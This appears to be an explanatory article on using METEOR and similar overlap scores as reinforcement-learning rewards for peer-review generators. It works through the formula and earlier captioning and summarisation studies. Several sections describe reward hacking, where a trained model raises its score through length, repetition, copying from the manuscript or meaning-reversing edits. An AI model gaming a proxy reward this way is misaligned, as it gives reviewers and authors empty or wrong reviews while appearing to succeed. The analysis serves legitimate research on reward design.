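# Training review generators on METEOR and similar word-overlap scores, and how to tell whether the reviews improve

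## Generated reviews, overlap scores and training by reward

A review generator is a language model that takes in a scientific paper and writes a peer review of it. Developers usually start with a general model and train it on reviews that people have written. Some then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several reviews of the same paper, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes reviews like the high-scoring ones more likely. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, based part of the reward on METEOR, which scores two texts on the words they share. METEOR's designers introduced it in 2005 to check machine translations. Reviews are very different from translations, so it is far from obvious that a higher METEOR score means a better review. Scientific peer review is the main place to look for an answer, because developers have used METEOR as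 a reward for reviews there.

### What a review is for, and why its quality is hard to score

Journals and conferences send a submitted paper to a few specialists before deciding whether to publish it. These reviewers look for errors, judge how new and important the work is, and advise the authors on what to fix. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated reviewing, distinguishes gatekeeping, which filters papers, from improving them, and finds that most current systems lean towards gatekeeping. The two jobs call for different reviews. An editor can reject a paper based on one paragraph that identifies a fatal flaw, while its author wants to know whether the flaw can be fixed and how.

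Error-finding is the easiest of these tasks to check, because errors can be inserted on purpose. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) added logical contradictions to conference papers and tested whether review systems found them. It argued that most evaluation had measured how well a system imitates human reviews. Judgements of importance have no known correct answers, and human reviews can't provide them because reviewers mostly raise different points. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) split reviews into separate comments and matched those with the same meaning. Two people reviewing the same paper shared about 29% of their points at Nature-family journals and 35% at ICLR, a machine learning conference. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied 82 Nature-family papers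 and found that one human reviewer covered 25.8% of another's criticisms.

Verdicts also vary between committees. NeurIPS 2021, another machine learning conference, gave a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, where coin-flipping at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35%. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review process had been rerun. Even agreement would not show that the verdicts were right. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which revisits an earlier NeurIPS experiment, reviewers' quality scores for accepted papers did not correlate with later citations, and the word "quality" may have covered several separate ideas.

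Reviews are hard to score automatically because a human review is only one of many reasonable reviews of a paper. A generated review can differ from it on nearly every point and still be right.

### Automated reviewing in 2026

General-purpose models now write reviews that experts often prefer to human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in less than a day and for under a dollar a paper. The system prompts a model in stages to check aspects such as evaluation and correctness, then has it criticise and revise its own draft. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members scored the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The widest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2, was for identifying technical errors. They also found the AI reviews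 more likely to overemphasise minor issues.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence. A reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three, against 48.2% for the top-rated human on each paper. Instructions limited the models to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8, which may have raised the models' average. The models also repeated one another more than humans did, with an overlap of 21.0% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% for pairs of humans.

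The strongest result came in October from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts. The AI reviews scored better on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that another AI model did much of the judging, and that the former editors who also judged had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. King and Worthington did test for one possible bias in the judging by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, but they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

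People still lead in the overall judgement of a paper. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), AI systems contributed 61% of all comments, but humans wrote 80% of the comments about novelty or the paper as a whole.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that most computer science conferences still forbid reviewers to use language models or allow them only for help with reading and polishing. In their survey of participants in ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with 24,661 submissions, 22.5% of reviewers under a complete ban admitted to using a model. The publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the wording of their own report but forbids them to share the manuscript with it, as Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*. AI feedback to authors before submission raises fewer objections, and ICML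 offered it on about 4,500 papers in January.

The systems in these comparisons steer a large general model with prompts and tools. Other systems use a model trained specifically for reviewing, usually a much smaller one. OpenReviewer, for example, is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 79,000 expert reviews. Wu and colleagues list four systems as trained with reinforcement learning, including REMOR and its successor REM-CTX.

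### Overlap scores

An overlap score is an automatic measure of how many words or word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text. Researchers at IBM devised the best-known one, BLEU, in 2001 for machine translation. BLEU mainly measures precision, the share of word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. These sequences are usually one to four words long. If repeats counted without limit, a translation consisting of the word "the" seven times would have perfect single-word precision against any reference that contains "the". BLEU therefore credits a word no more often than it appears in the reference. A further penalty lowers the score of texts that are too short.

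ROUGE, from 2004, was designed to score summaries. It leans towards recall, which is the share of the reference's words or sequences that the summary reproduces. One version finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR combines precision and recall of single words, with more weight on recall, and lowers the score when the matches are scattered. It can also match word stems and synonyms.

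Take the reference sentence "The study lacks a control group" and three invented candidates.

- "The study lacks controls" has three exact matches, so its precision is 3/4 and its recall 3/6. If "controls" counts as a match for "control", these rise to 4/4 and 4/6.
- "There is no comparison arm" makes the same criticism and has no exact match at all.
- "The study has a control group" contradicts the reference and scores 5/6 on both.

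Such accidents matter less in translation than in reviewing, where two good reviews of the same paper can make different points. Good translations of a sentence have the same meaning, so they tend to share many words, and averaging over a large set of sentences reduces the effect of the exceptions.

Overlap scores are attractive as rewards because they take very little compute, need no human judge and give the same number every time. Expert judgement is much slower. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. REMOR's reinforcement learning used some 1,700 papers with four generated reviews apiece. If each review contained four criticisms, experts working at that pace would have needed more than 4,000 hours to grade a single training run.

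Overlap scores also give partial credit, which a right-or-wrong check cannot do. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, chose BLEU as a reward for spoken question answering and speech translation for this reason, since an open question can have several valid answers. However, Wu and colleagues, in their comparison of evaluation methods, say that overlap scores give a shallow assessment and can penalise valid feedback that uses different words. The score also depends on the reference text, which need not be a human review. Taechoyotin and Acuna compared each generated review with the manuscript itself, which changes what the score measures.

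### From imitation to reward

Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer shows the model a manuscript and the opening words of a human review, then adjusts the model to make the reviewer's next word more probable. Over thousands of reviews, the model learns the format and tone of a review and some habits of criticism. Wu and colleagues report that models given only a prompt tended to write generic, overly positive reviews and often missed the required format.

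Fine-tuning a model to imitate human reviews gives the word that identifies a flaw no more weight than the word "the". The model learns from careless reviewers as well as careful ones, and fine-tuning never scores a finished review as a whole. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing the next word. It writes a complete review and receives one reward for it. The reward can come from any program that returns a number. It does not have to be a smooth function of the model's parameters, so a count of matching words can be used.

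Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops the second model. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average as the standard:

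advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four reviews of one manuscript, and the reward is METEOR against that manuscript. The scores here are invented.

| Review | Contents | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restates the method and results at length, with one vague criticism | 0.20 | +0.05 | +1.67 |
| B | Asks for two further experiments and gives reasons | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.33 |
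| C | Praises the paper in general terms | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.33 |
| D | Shows in four sentences that test data leaked into the training data | 0.12 | −0.03 | −1.00 |

The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.03. Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which changes the advantages but not their order. The training step makes the words of A more probable in their context and the words of B, C and D less probable, with the largest decrease for D. In the basic form of GRPO, every word in a review gets the same advantage, so the step raises the probability of A's vague criticism as well as its restatement, and lowers the probability of D's correct finding along with the rest of that review. Clipping keeps the step small by limiting how far any word's probability can usefully move in one update.

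Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a trivial difference in METEOR can push the policy as hard as a substantial one. If the four scores were 0.155, 0.149, 0.149 and 0.147, the gaps would be a tenth as large, but the advantages would be exactly the same. The advantages are all zero only when the scores are equal, and then, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the policy learns nothing from the group, however bad its outputs were.

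The original GRPO method averages over the words of each output, so a long review is penalised less per word than a short one with the same negative advantage. *OR Else* (2026) describes GRPO's known bias towards longer outputs and a variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects it.

### The KL term

Left alone, the policy would move towards whatever scores highest, readable or not. GRPO therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each word the policy has written, *DeepSeekMath* computes

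q − ln q − 1

where q is the starting model's probability for that word divided by the policy's. If the two agree, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the starting model gave a word a probability of 0.10 and the policy now gives it 0.20, q is 0.5 and the penalty about 0.19. At a policy probability of 0.50 it is about 0.81. Training multiplies this by a coefficient, β, which was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath. The penalty enters the training objective directly and leaves the rewards alone, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the advantages in the table would stay as they are.

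Elmakies and colleagues got stable training with β at 0.02 and groups of eight. Training diverged when β was zero, especially on larger datasets, and values above 0.02 limited the reward.

The KL term resists change whether it is good or bad, so it would resist a drift towards review D as much as it resists the drift towards review A.

### Proxies and metric gaming

METEOR in this example is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people want. Metric gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when the trained score rises but quality stays the same or falls. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. In the table, A scores higher than D because of how the score is calculated.

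Here is an invented review of the kind that such training could favour:

> The paper proposes a graph encoder for predicting protein stability and trains it on 12,000 proteins. The graph encoder uses attention. The experiments compare the graph encoder with four baselines on three benchmarks of protein stability. The discussion of the graph encoder and the baselines could go further.

Nearly every content word in the review comes from the manuscript, and a longer version written the same way would include more of them. An editor can't learn from it whether the results hold, and an author can't act on it. A reviewer who wrote only "Forty of the test proteins are also in the training set" would have helped both but scored much lower. Taechoyotin and Acuna note that a METEOR score of 1.0 is not ideal because the review would have to be long enough to contain the whole manuscript.

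Generic text can also raise a review's score on measures that compare meaning. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a language model matched the points in AI reviews with those in human reviews, and a single broad sentence of praise matched six human observations. The study used only weaknesses for its main measure, because a criticism usually concerns one particular limitation. The study evaluated existing reviews, but training a model on a count that included praise would reward it for writing more of these broad sentences.

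This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide to quality once it becomes the target. A word-overlap score can track quality reasonably well when reviewers aren't trying to raise it, because a reviewer who engages closely with a paper naturally uses more of its vocabulary. Reinforcement learning breaks that link by rewarding whatever raises the score, including use of the paper's vocabulary without close engagement. Quality may rise with the score for a while and fall later, so good results early in training don't guarantee good results at the end.

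## How METEOR is calculated and what raises a review's score

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to improve on BLEU, objecting that BLEU had no direct measure of recall and that its scores for single sentences could be meaningless. A translation that shares no four-word sequence with the reference gets a BLEU score of zero, however good it is. METEOR avoids this by matching single words and scoring their order separately.

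### The 2005 formula

METEOR first pairs words in the candidate, the text being scored, with words in the reference text. Each word can have at most one partner. METEOR pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and finally synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each step considers only words that are still unpaired. If several alignments pair the same number of words, METEOR uses the one that would have the fewest crossing lines if the texts were written one above the other and a line joined each pair.

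The synonym pass matches two words if they have any sense in common, regardless of context, so "bank" can match "trust" because both can mean to rely on something.

METEOR then computes the score from the number of matches, the number of words in each text, and the number of chunks. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts.

P = matches / words in the candidate

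R = matches / words in the reference

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

score = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

P is precision and R is recall. Fmean averages the two, giving recall nine times the weight of precision. The penalty is close to zero when the matches form one long run and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no two matches are adjacent. Scrambling a text can therefore lower its score by up to half.

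Banerjee and Lavie illustrate chunks with the candidate "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". All six candidate words match, so P is 1 and R is 6/7, which gives an Fmean of 0.870. The missing "then" splits the matches into two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". The penalty is therefore 0.5 × (2/6)³, or 0.019, and the score is 0.853.

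NLTK's *Sample usage for meteor*, a page of tests for a widely used Python library, has an example with an extra word instead of a missing one. The candidate "The cat was sat on the mat" scores 0.965 against the reference "The cat sat on the mat". The extra word lowers the score by 3.5%, while the missing word in the president sentence lowered it by nearly 15%. This weighting makes sense for translation, since a reader can skip an extra word but can't recover a missing one.

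On the same page, "on the mat sat the cat" scores exactly 0.5 against the same reference, even though every word matches. The alignment with the fewest crossings pairs the first "the" in one text with the first "the" in the other, so no two matched words are adjacent in both texts. Pairing them the other way round would keep "on the mat" and "the cat" whole and give a score of 0.94. The rule for choosing an alignment therefore affects the score a good deal, and more so in long texts, where common words have hundreds of possible matches.

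### Agreement with human judges of translation

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on English translations of Chinese and Arabic sentences that human judges had rated for adequacy and fluency. They measured agreement with the judges by correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For Chinese, they compared only seven translation systems, averaging each system's scores over all 920 sentences. METEOR's correlation with the judges was 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU. Recall alone reached 0.941, so most of the gain over BLEU came from counting recall.

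For individual translations the correlation was much lower, at 0.347 for Arabic and 0.331 for Chinese, so METEOR accounted for only about 11 or 12% of the variation in the judges' ratings. Some of the shortfall was due to the judges, who often disagreed with one another. Correcting for differences in how they used the scale raised the correlations to 0.403 and 0.365. Matching stems and synonyms as well as exact words helped a little, raising the uncorrected Arabic correlation from 0.312 to 0.347.

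The lower figures are the relevant ones for a reward. A developer who compares two translation systems averages over hundreds of sentences, so METEOR's random errors mostly cancel. GRPO scores each text separately and compares its reward with those of a handful of others. Over thousands of such groups, random errors also cancel to some extent, but systematic ones don't. If METEOR gives longer texts higher scores in every group, each training step pushes the model toward longer texts.

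Later tests come closer to what GRPO requires, because they compare translations of the same sentence. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.214 for English. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs the metric ranks as the judges did, minus the share it ranks the other way. Leaving ties aside, 0.214 means that METEOR ranked about 61% of pairs as the judges did. BLEU, at 0.124, did so for 56%, and guessing would give 50%. The translations in each pair came from different systems. Outputs of one policy probably resemble each other more, which would make them harder to rank.

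None of this is evidence about reviews, and translation may have been an unusually easy case for a single score. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) examined human ratings for six kinds of generated text. In translation, fluency and adequacy had a correlation of 0.69, according to earlier work that the paper cites. In the other tasks, ratings on different criteria mostly had low or moderate correlations, so one number couldn't represent them all. A review has at least as many separate qualities as a summary or a dialogue turn, and it can be fluent and specific but still wrong.

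### Later versions and common software

Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, replaced the fixed numbers in the formula with three parameters:

Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

penalty = γ × (chunks / matches)^β

Here α sets the weight on recall, γ the largest possible penalty, and β how fast the penalty shrinks as the chunks get longer. Setting α to 0.9, β to 3 and γ to 0.5 gives the 2005 formula. Lavie and Agarwal searched for values that would make the scores agree better with human judges, and lowered all three. On their test set of Arabic translations, the correlation for individual translations rose only slightly, from 0.570 to 0.578. Both figures are well above those of 2005, which shows how much the result depends on the test set.

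*Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) describes a version that also matches paraphrases, gives English content words three times the weight of function words such as "the", and prefers the alignment with the fewest chunks. Denkowski and Lavie published several sets of parameters for different purposes. The table shows what some versions would deduct from two texts. The first has 320 matches scattered across 240 chunks, and the second is 400 words copied in one piece.

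| Version for English | α | β | γ | Penalty, scattered matches | Penalty, copied passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 21% | 0% |
| 2007 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 2011, Ranking | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 57% | 18% |
| 2011, Tuning | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.1% |

Anyone who computes METEOR in Python is probably using the 2005 values. They are the defaults in NLTK (Krishna, *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*) and in Hugging Face's evaluation library, which calls NLTK's code. The Java program described in Denkowski's *Meteor 1.5* uses the Ranking values by default. Its sample output has a penalty of 0.51 and a final score of 0.320. With the 2005 penalty, the same matches would score about 0.63. Two METEOR scores are therefore comparable only if the same program produced them with the same settings.

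A review's score also depends on the version of the program. A developers' post, *A request for someone to verify this fix please*, explains that NLTK's code once left some matched words in the list of words still to be matched, so near-matches such as "create" and "creates" counted twice and the score could exceed 1. A policy trained on that version would have earned extra reward for using variants of the reference's words.

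METEOR's developers saw a problem with using it as a training target. Denkowski and Lavie warned in 2011 that tuning a translation system on a recall-weighted metric would lead to "pathological translations" that score badly on other metrics. They designed the Tuning version of METEOR for this purpose, weighting precision and recall equally, and described it as much harder to game. How much this helps with reviews depends on the reference text.

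### What raises the score against a manuscript

Developers have compared generated reviews with two kinds of reference text. Wu and colleagues list METEOR among the measures of similarity to a reference review. In REMOR, Taechoyotin and Acuna used the manuscript as the reference, to measure whether a review is about that paper. They cite the 2005 formula, which the calculations below also use.

The formula is easier to follow in another form. Since P and R have the same number of matches on top, Fmean simplifies to

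Fmean = 10 × matches / (9 × words in the reference + words in the candidate)

Suppose the manuscript has 8,000 words and the review has 400, of which 320 match. The denominator of Fmean is 9 × 8,000 + 400, or 72,400, and only the 400 depends on the review's length. Fmean is therefore (10 × 320) / 72,400, or 0.0442. Leaving out the review's length would give (10/9)R, or 0.0444. Precision has almost no influence here, so the score is nearly proportional to the number of matched words.

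With 240 chunks, the penalty is 21% and the score 0.035. This is a realistic size, since the human reviews in REMOR's data average 0.026. Here are some variations on the same review, with the copied text aligned so as to give the fewest chunks:

| Text scored against the 8,000-word manuscript | Words | Matches | Chunks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review | 400 | 320 | 240 | 0.035 |
| A review half as long, with the same rates | 200 | 160 | 120 | 0.017 |
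| A review twice as long, with the same rates | 800 | 640 | 480 | 0.069 |
| The review plus 400 words that match nothing | 800 | 320 | 240 | 0.035 |
| A passage copied from the manuscript | 400 | 400 | 1 | 0.055 |

Doubling a review's length almost exactly doubles its score. A policy could also raise its score by choosing words that fit the paper better, but that gain is limited because no more than 100% of the words can match. Going from 80% to 90% would raise the score by an eighth, as would adding 50 words that match at the original 80% rate. The policy can keep adding words until it reaches the limit on output length.

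A review's length also limits its score. A 60-word review that points out a fatal flaw can't score above 0.0083 against this manuscript, even if every word matches and all the matches form a single chunk, while a vague 400-word summary scores four times as high.

An unmatched extra word barely lowers Fmean. In the table, 400 such words lower it only from 0.0442 to 0.0440. Added text therefore raises Fmean as long as more than one new word in 226 finds a match, and any English prose about the paper will exceed that rate. The penalty doesn't change this. At worst, when every match in a review stands alone, it halves what a further isolated match adds.

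The gains are small on METEOR's scale of 0 to 1, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so when METEOR is the only reward, small gains affect training as much as large ones would.

#### Repetition

Each word can match at most one partner, so a review gets credit for repeating a word only as many times as the reference contains it. This limit works when the reference is a sentence but hardly applies when it is a manuscript. If the paper contains "encoder" 60 times, the first 60 uses of "encoder" in the review can all match. A policy could write the same 400-word review twice in a row and score nearly as well as the 800-word review in the table. The score would be slightly lower because some words occur only once or twice in the manuscript. Each repetition beyond the manuscript's count goes unmatched and lowers the score by about one part in 72,000.

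#### Copying

The penalty for scattered matches was meant to lower the score of text with jumbled word order, so a copied passage avoids it. Every word in the passage also matches. In the table, 400 copied words score 0.055, 58% more than a review of the same length. A policy can also benefit from copying short phrases. The chunks in the example review average one and a third words. If the policy reused enough of the paper's phrases to raise the average to two words, with the same number of matches, the score would rise by 19%.

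NLTK's code weakens this effect by accident. Its documentation describes choosing the alignment with the fewest crossings, but the code never compares alignments. It works backwards from the candidate's last word, matching each word to its last unmatched occurrence in the reference. If a passage is copied from the middle of the manuscript, each "the" and "of" in it will match a later one, perhaps in the conclusion, and every such match breaks a chunk. If this left 300 chunks among the 400 matches, the copied passage would score 0.044, still a quarter higher than the ordinary review. A copied passage is sure to stay in one chunk only if it comes at the very end of both the manuscript and the review. Many manuscripts end with a list of references or an appendix.

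The later Ranking parameters reward copying more. Based on the penalties in the earlier table, unbroken matches are worth 1.9 times as much as scattered ones with the Ranking values, up from 1.3 times with the 2005 values.

Reviewers may have good reasons to repeat a paper's words. They commonly begin with a summary, and they have to name an experiment to criticize it. But METEOR gives the same credit for naming the experiment without criticizing it. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) observed this in the untrained base model for *REM-CTX*, a later system that also gives the model descriptions of the figures in the paper under review. They attributed the base model's relatively high METEOR score to its repeating the material it had been given, and the model's reviews seemed to lack criticism.

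Some of the most useful comments can't match at all. A reviewer who asks for a comparison with an overlooked method has to use a name that isn't in the manuscript. The unmatched name doesn't lower the score, but a summary sentence of the same length would have added more to it.

### What raises the score against a human review

A human review is a much shorter reference, so precision has more influence. Suppose the reference and the generated review each have 400 words, and 160 of them match. Precision, recall and Fmean are all 0.40. If the policy instead writes 1,200 words and 280 match, precision falls to 0.23, but recall rises to 0.70 and Fmean to 0.58. If the matches are equally scattered in both reviews, the penalty reduces both scores by the same proportion, and the longer review still scores higher.

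So greater length raises Fmean here too. Only 120 of the extra 800 words were matches, about one in seven, but one in 25 would have been enough to keep Fmean from falling. The reference has only 400 words, which limits the number of possible matches. But a rambling text of 4,000 words that matched all 400 would still have an Fmean of 0.53, well above the concise review's 0.40.

Repeating text lowers the score when the reference is short. If the policy wrote its 400-word review twice and the second copy matched no more words in the reference, Fmean would drop from 0.40 to 0.36. To gain from length, the policy has to add different words. It could do this by raising more points, which might make the review better, or by adding stock reviewing phrases that the human reviewer might also have used.

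The balanced weights of the Tuning version remove much of this incentive. With α at 0.5, the 400-word review keeps its Fmean of 0.40, while the 1,200-word review gets 0.35 and the 4,000-word review gets 0.18. The balanced weights would not help much if the reference were an 8,000-word manuscript. Both the 400-word and 800-word reviews are short compared with the manuscript, so the longer one would still score almost twice as high, at 0.145 against 0.076. A developer who rewards overlap with the manuscript needs another way to control length.

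When the reference is a human review, a generated review may well make a correct criticism that the human missed, since reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points. METEOR gives no credit for that criticism beyond chance matches. Using several human reviews as references doesn't solve this, because METEOR scores the generated review against each one separately and keeps the best score. The policy therefore gains by closely resembling one reviewer and gets nothing extra for covering the concerns of all of them.

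Scores for overlap with human reviews may barely differ between systems. *TreeReview* (2025) compared several review generators on ROUGE and on BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, and found only marginal differences. It noted that two reviews can share much of their phrasing but differ greatly in their insights, and used human judges and language models for the main evaluation.

METEOR agreed more closely with human judgement in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law. People graded 45 solutions without knowing who had written them, and METEOR's correlation with their grades was 0.72. That is far higher than in the translation tests and well above the 0.32 of a measure based on the meaning of whole sentences. Longer solutions tended to get both higher grades and higher METEOR scores, but the correlation only weakened, and did not disappear, when the analysis allowed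 for length. However, the graders marked against a model solution, which METEOR also used as its reference. Legal problems of this kind have an expected answer with expected terms, which reviews do not. Also, nobody had trained the systems in the benchmark to raise their METEOR scores.

### Contradictions and false claims

Since METEOR only counts and orders words, a small word that reverses the meaning of a sentence has a small effect. Take a human review that contains the sentence "The ablation study does not support the main claim". (An ablation study removes parts of a system to see which ones matter.) Here are two candidates:

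- "The ablation study does support the main claim" contradicts the reviewer. It has eight matches in two chunks and scores 0.89.
- "The ablation study fails to support the main claim" agrees with the reviewer. It has seven matches in two chunks and scores 0.77.

The difference nearly disappears when the reference is a manuscript. Suppose the 400-word review from the earlier example includes the sentence "The experiments support the main claim", and the policy changes it to "The experiments do not support the main claim". Almost any manuscript contains "do" and "not" many times, so both new words match. The edit reverses the review's judgment of the paper's central result, but the score rises from 0.0349 to 0.0351, only because the sentence is two words longer.

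False statements of fact can also score high. Sai and colleagues give the example of changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". With the true sentence as reference, the false one matches five of six words in a single chunk and scores 0.83 on METEOR. They built 34 templates for such changes, including negations, and asked people how much each change should lower the score. For several kinds of change, scores from the 25 automatic metrics they tested did not change as people said they should.

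Rare words that carry the meaning also affect the score much less than common ones. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) replaced single words throughout a set of image captions. Replacing "people" lowered METEOR by less than 0.4 points out of 100, while replacing every "a" lowered it by 17.9% of its value. METEOR did better than BLEU, which lost 53.8%. The 2011 version of METEOR addresses this by giving content words extra weight, but NLTK's code has no such weighting.

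Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, rejected measures like BLEU as the reward for their review generator because these measures fail to capture technical nuance. Better matching of words or meanings would fix some of the examples above, but it would not show whether a criticism is true. "Forty of the test proteins are also in the training set" gets the same METEOR score whether the reviewer found the forty proteins or made them up. A person or program has to check the data to find out which, because comparing the criticism with the wording of the manuscript or another review can't settle it.

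## What happened when other text generators were trained on overlap scores

METEOR's formula rewards length, repetition and copying, but a model trained on it won't necessarily learn to produce them. Writing better might be the easiest way to raise the score, at least at first. Researchers have trained text generators on overlap scores since at least 2015, often for machine translation but also for captions, summaries and answers to questions. Some of these models improved, while others began to produce almost unreadable text.

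### Image captions

*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) trained a model to write one-sentence captions for photographs. It used the COCO dataset, which has at least five human captions for each picture. The model first learned to imitate those captions, much as in supervised fine-tuning, and was then trained with reinforcement learning on one of several rewards.

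One reward was a weighted sum of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr. CIDEr is an overlap score designed for captions. Liu and colleagues chose the weights to make the scores similar in size, and METEOR supplied about a quarter of the total. Another reward, SPIDEr, added CIDEr to SPICE, which turns each caption into a graph of objects, their attributes and their relations, and compares the graphs instead of the wording.

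The model trained on the overlap mix beat the SPIDEr model on all seven scores that the COCO benchmark reports, including METEOR (0.257 against 0.251), but human raters ranked the two models the other way round. Liu and colleagues took each model's captions for 492 pictures and showed each caption to three raters. The raters accepted 38% of the captions from the model trained only by imitation. Training with either reward raised this figure significantly, but SPIDEr raised it about 4 points more than the overlap mix. Raters accepted 87% of captions written by people.

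So training on overlap scores did improve the captions, although the scores then picked the wrong one of the two trained models.

Training on SPICE alone went badly. Its captions were long and repetitive, and one for a picture of a fire engine included the words "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". Yet earlier research had found that SPICE agreed with human ratings better than any of the other metrics did. Liu and colleagues concluded that a good metric has to meet two criteria:

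1. Captions that people consider good get high scores.
2. Captions that get high scores are ones that people consider good.

SPICE meets the first criterion but not the second. A study that correlates a metric with human ratings can easily miss this, because its captions come from people or from systems not trained on the metric, and few of those captions mention the same bus three times. Reinforcement learning exposes such failures because it makes high-scoring captions more common, whether or not they are good.

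METEOR fails both criteria when the reference text is the manuscript, because a short review that identifies a fatal flaw scores low and a passage copied from the manuscript scores high. When the reference is a human review, METEOR still fails the first criterion, because a good review that makes different points from the human's scores low.

### News summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE based on the longest shared series of words, as a reward for summarizing news articles. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most probable next word. If the sampled summary scored higher, training made it more likely. GRPO works on the same principle but compares each output's score with the average of a group.

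Paulus and colleagues compared three models. One learned only by imitating human summaries, one went on to train on ROUGE-L alone, and one went on to train on a mixture of the two objectives:

mixed loss = γ × reward loss + (1 − γ) × imitation loss

They set γ to 0.9984, partly because the two losses differ in size. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles for readability and relevance, from 1 to 10.

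*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with a different model, in which three people rated summaries of 50 articles. The table gives both sets of results. The raters differed, so the ratings are comparable only within each study.

| Study and training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
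| Paulus and colleagues: imitation | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE-L reward mixed with imitation | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| Scialom and colleagues: imitation | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward mixed with imitation | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and question scores, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and question scores, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

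In both studies, the model with the highest ROUGE-L was the least readable. Paulus and colleagues print their ROUGE-only model's summary of a motor-racing story. It begins with two good sentences and then breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, while the imitation model's summary, which contains only one fragment, scored 41.6. Fragments at the end of a summary can match a few more words of the reference, and ROUGE does not penalize them for being fragments. A reward based on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, made nearly all the summaries run to the maximum length, and many broke off in mid-sentence.

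Paulus and colleagues repaired the damage by mixing in the imitation objective. This objective works somewhat like the KL term in GRPO, but it pulls the model towards the human summaries instead of the starting model. Adding it didn't make the summaries accurate. The mixed model's summary of the racing story is readable but describes Jenson Button as someone's teammate in 11 races, when the article is about Hamilton and Rosberg. The raters scored only readability and relevance, so such errors may have had little effect on the model's ratings.

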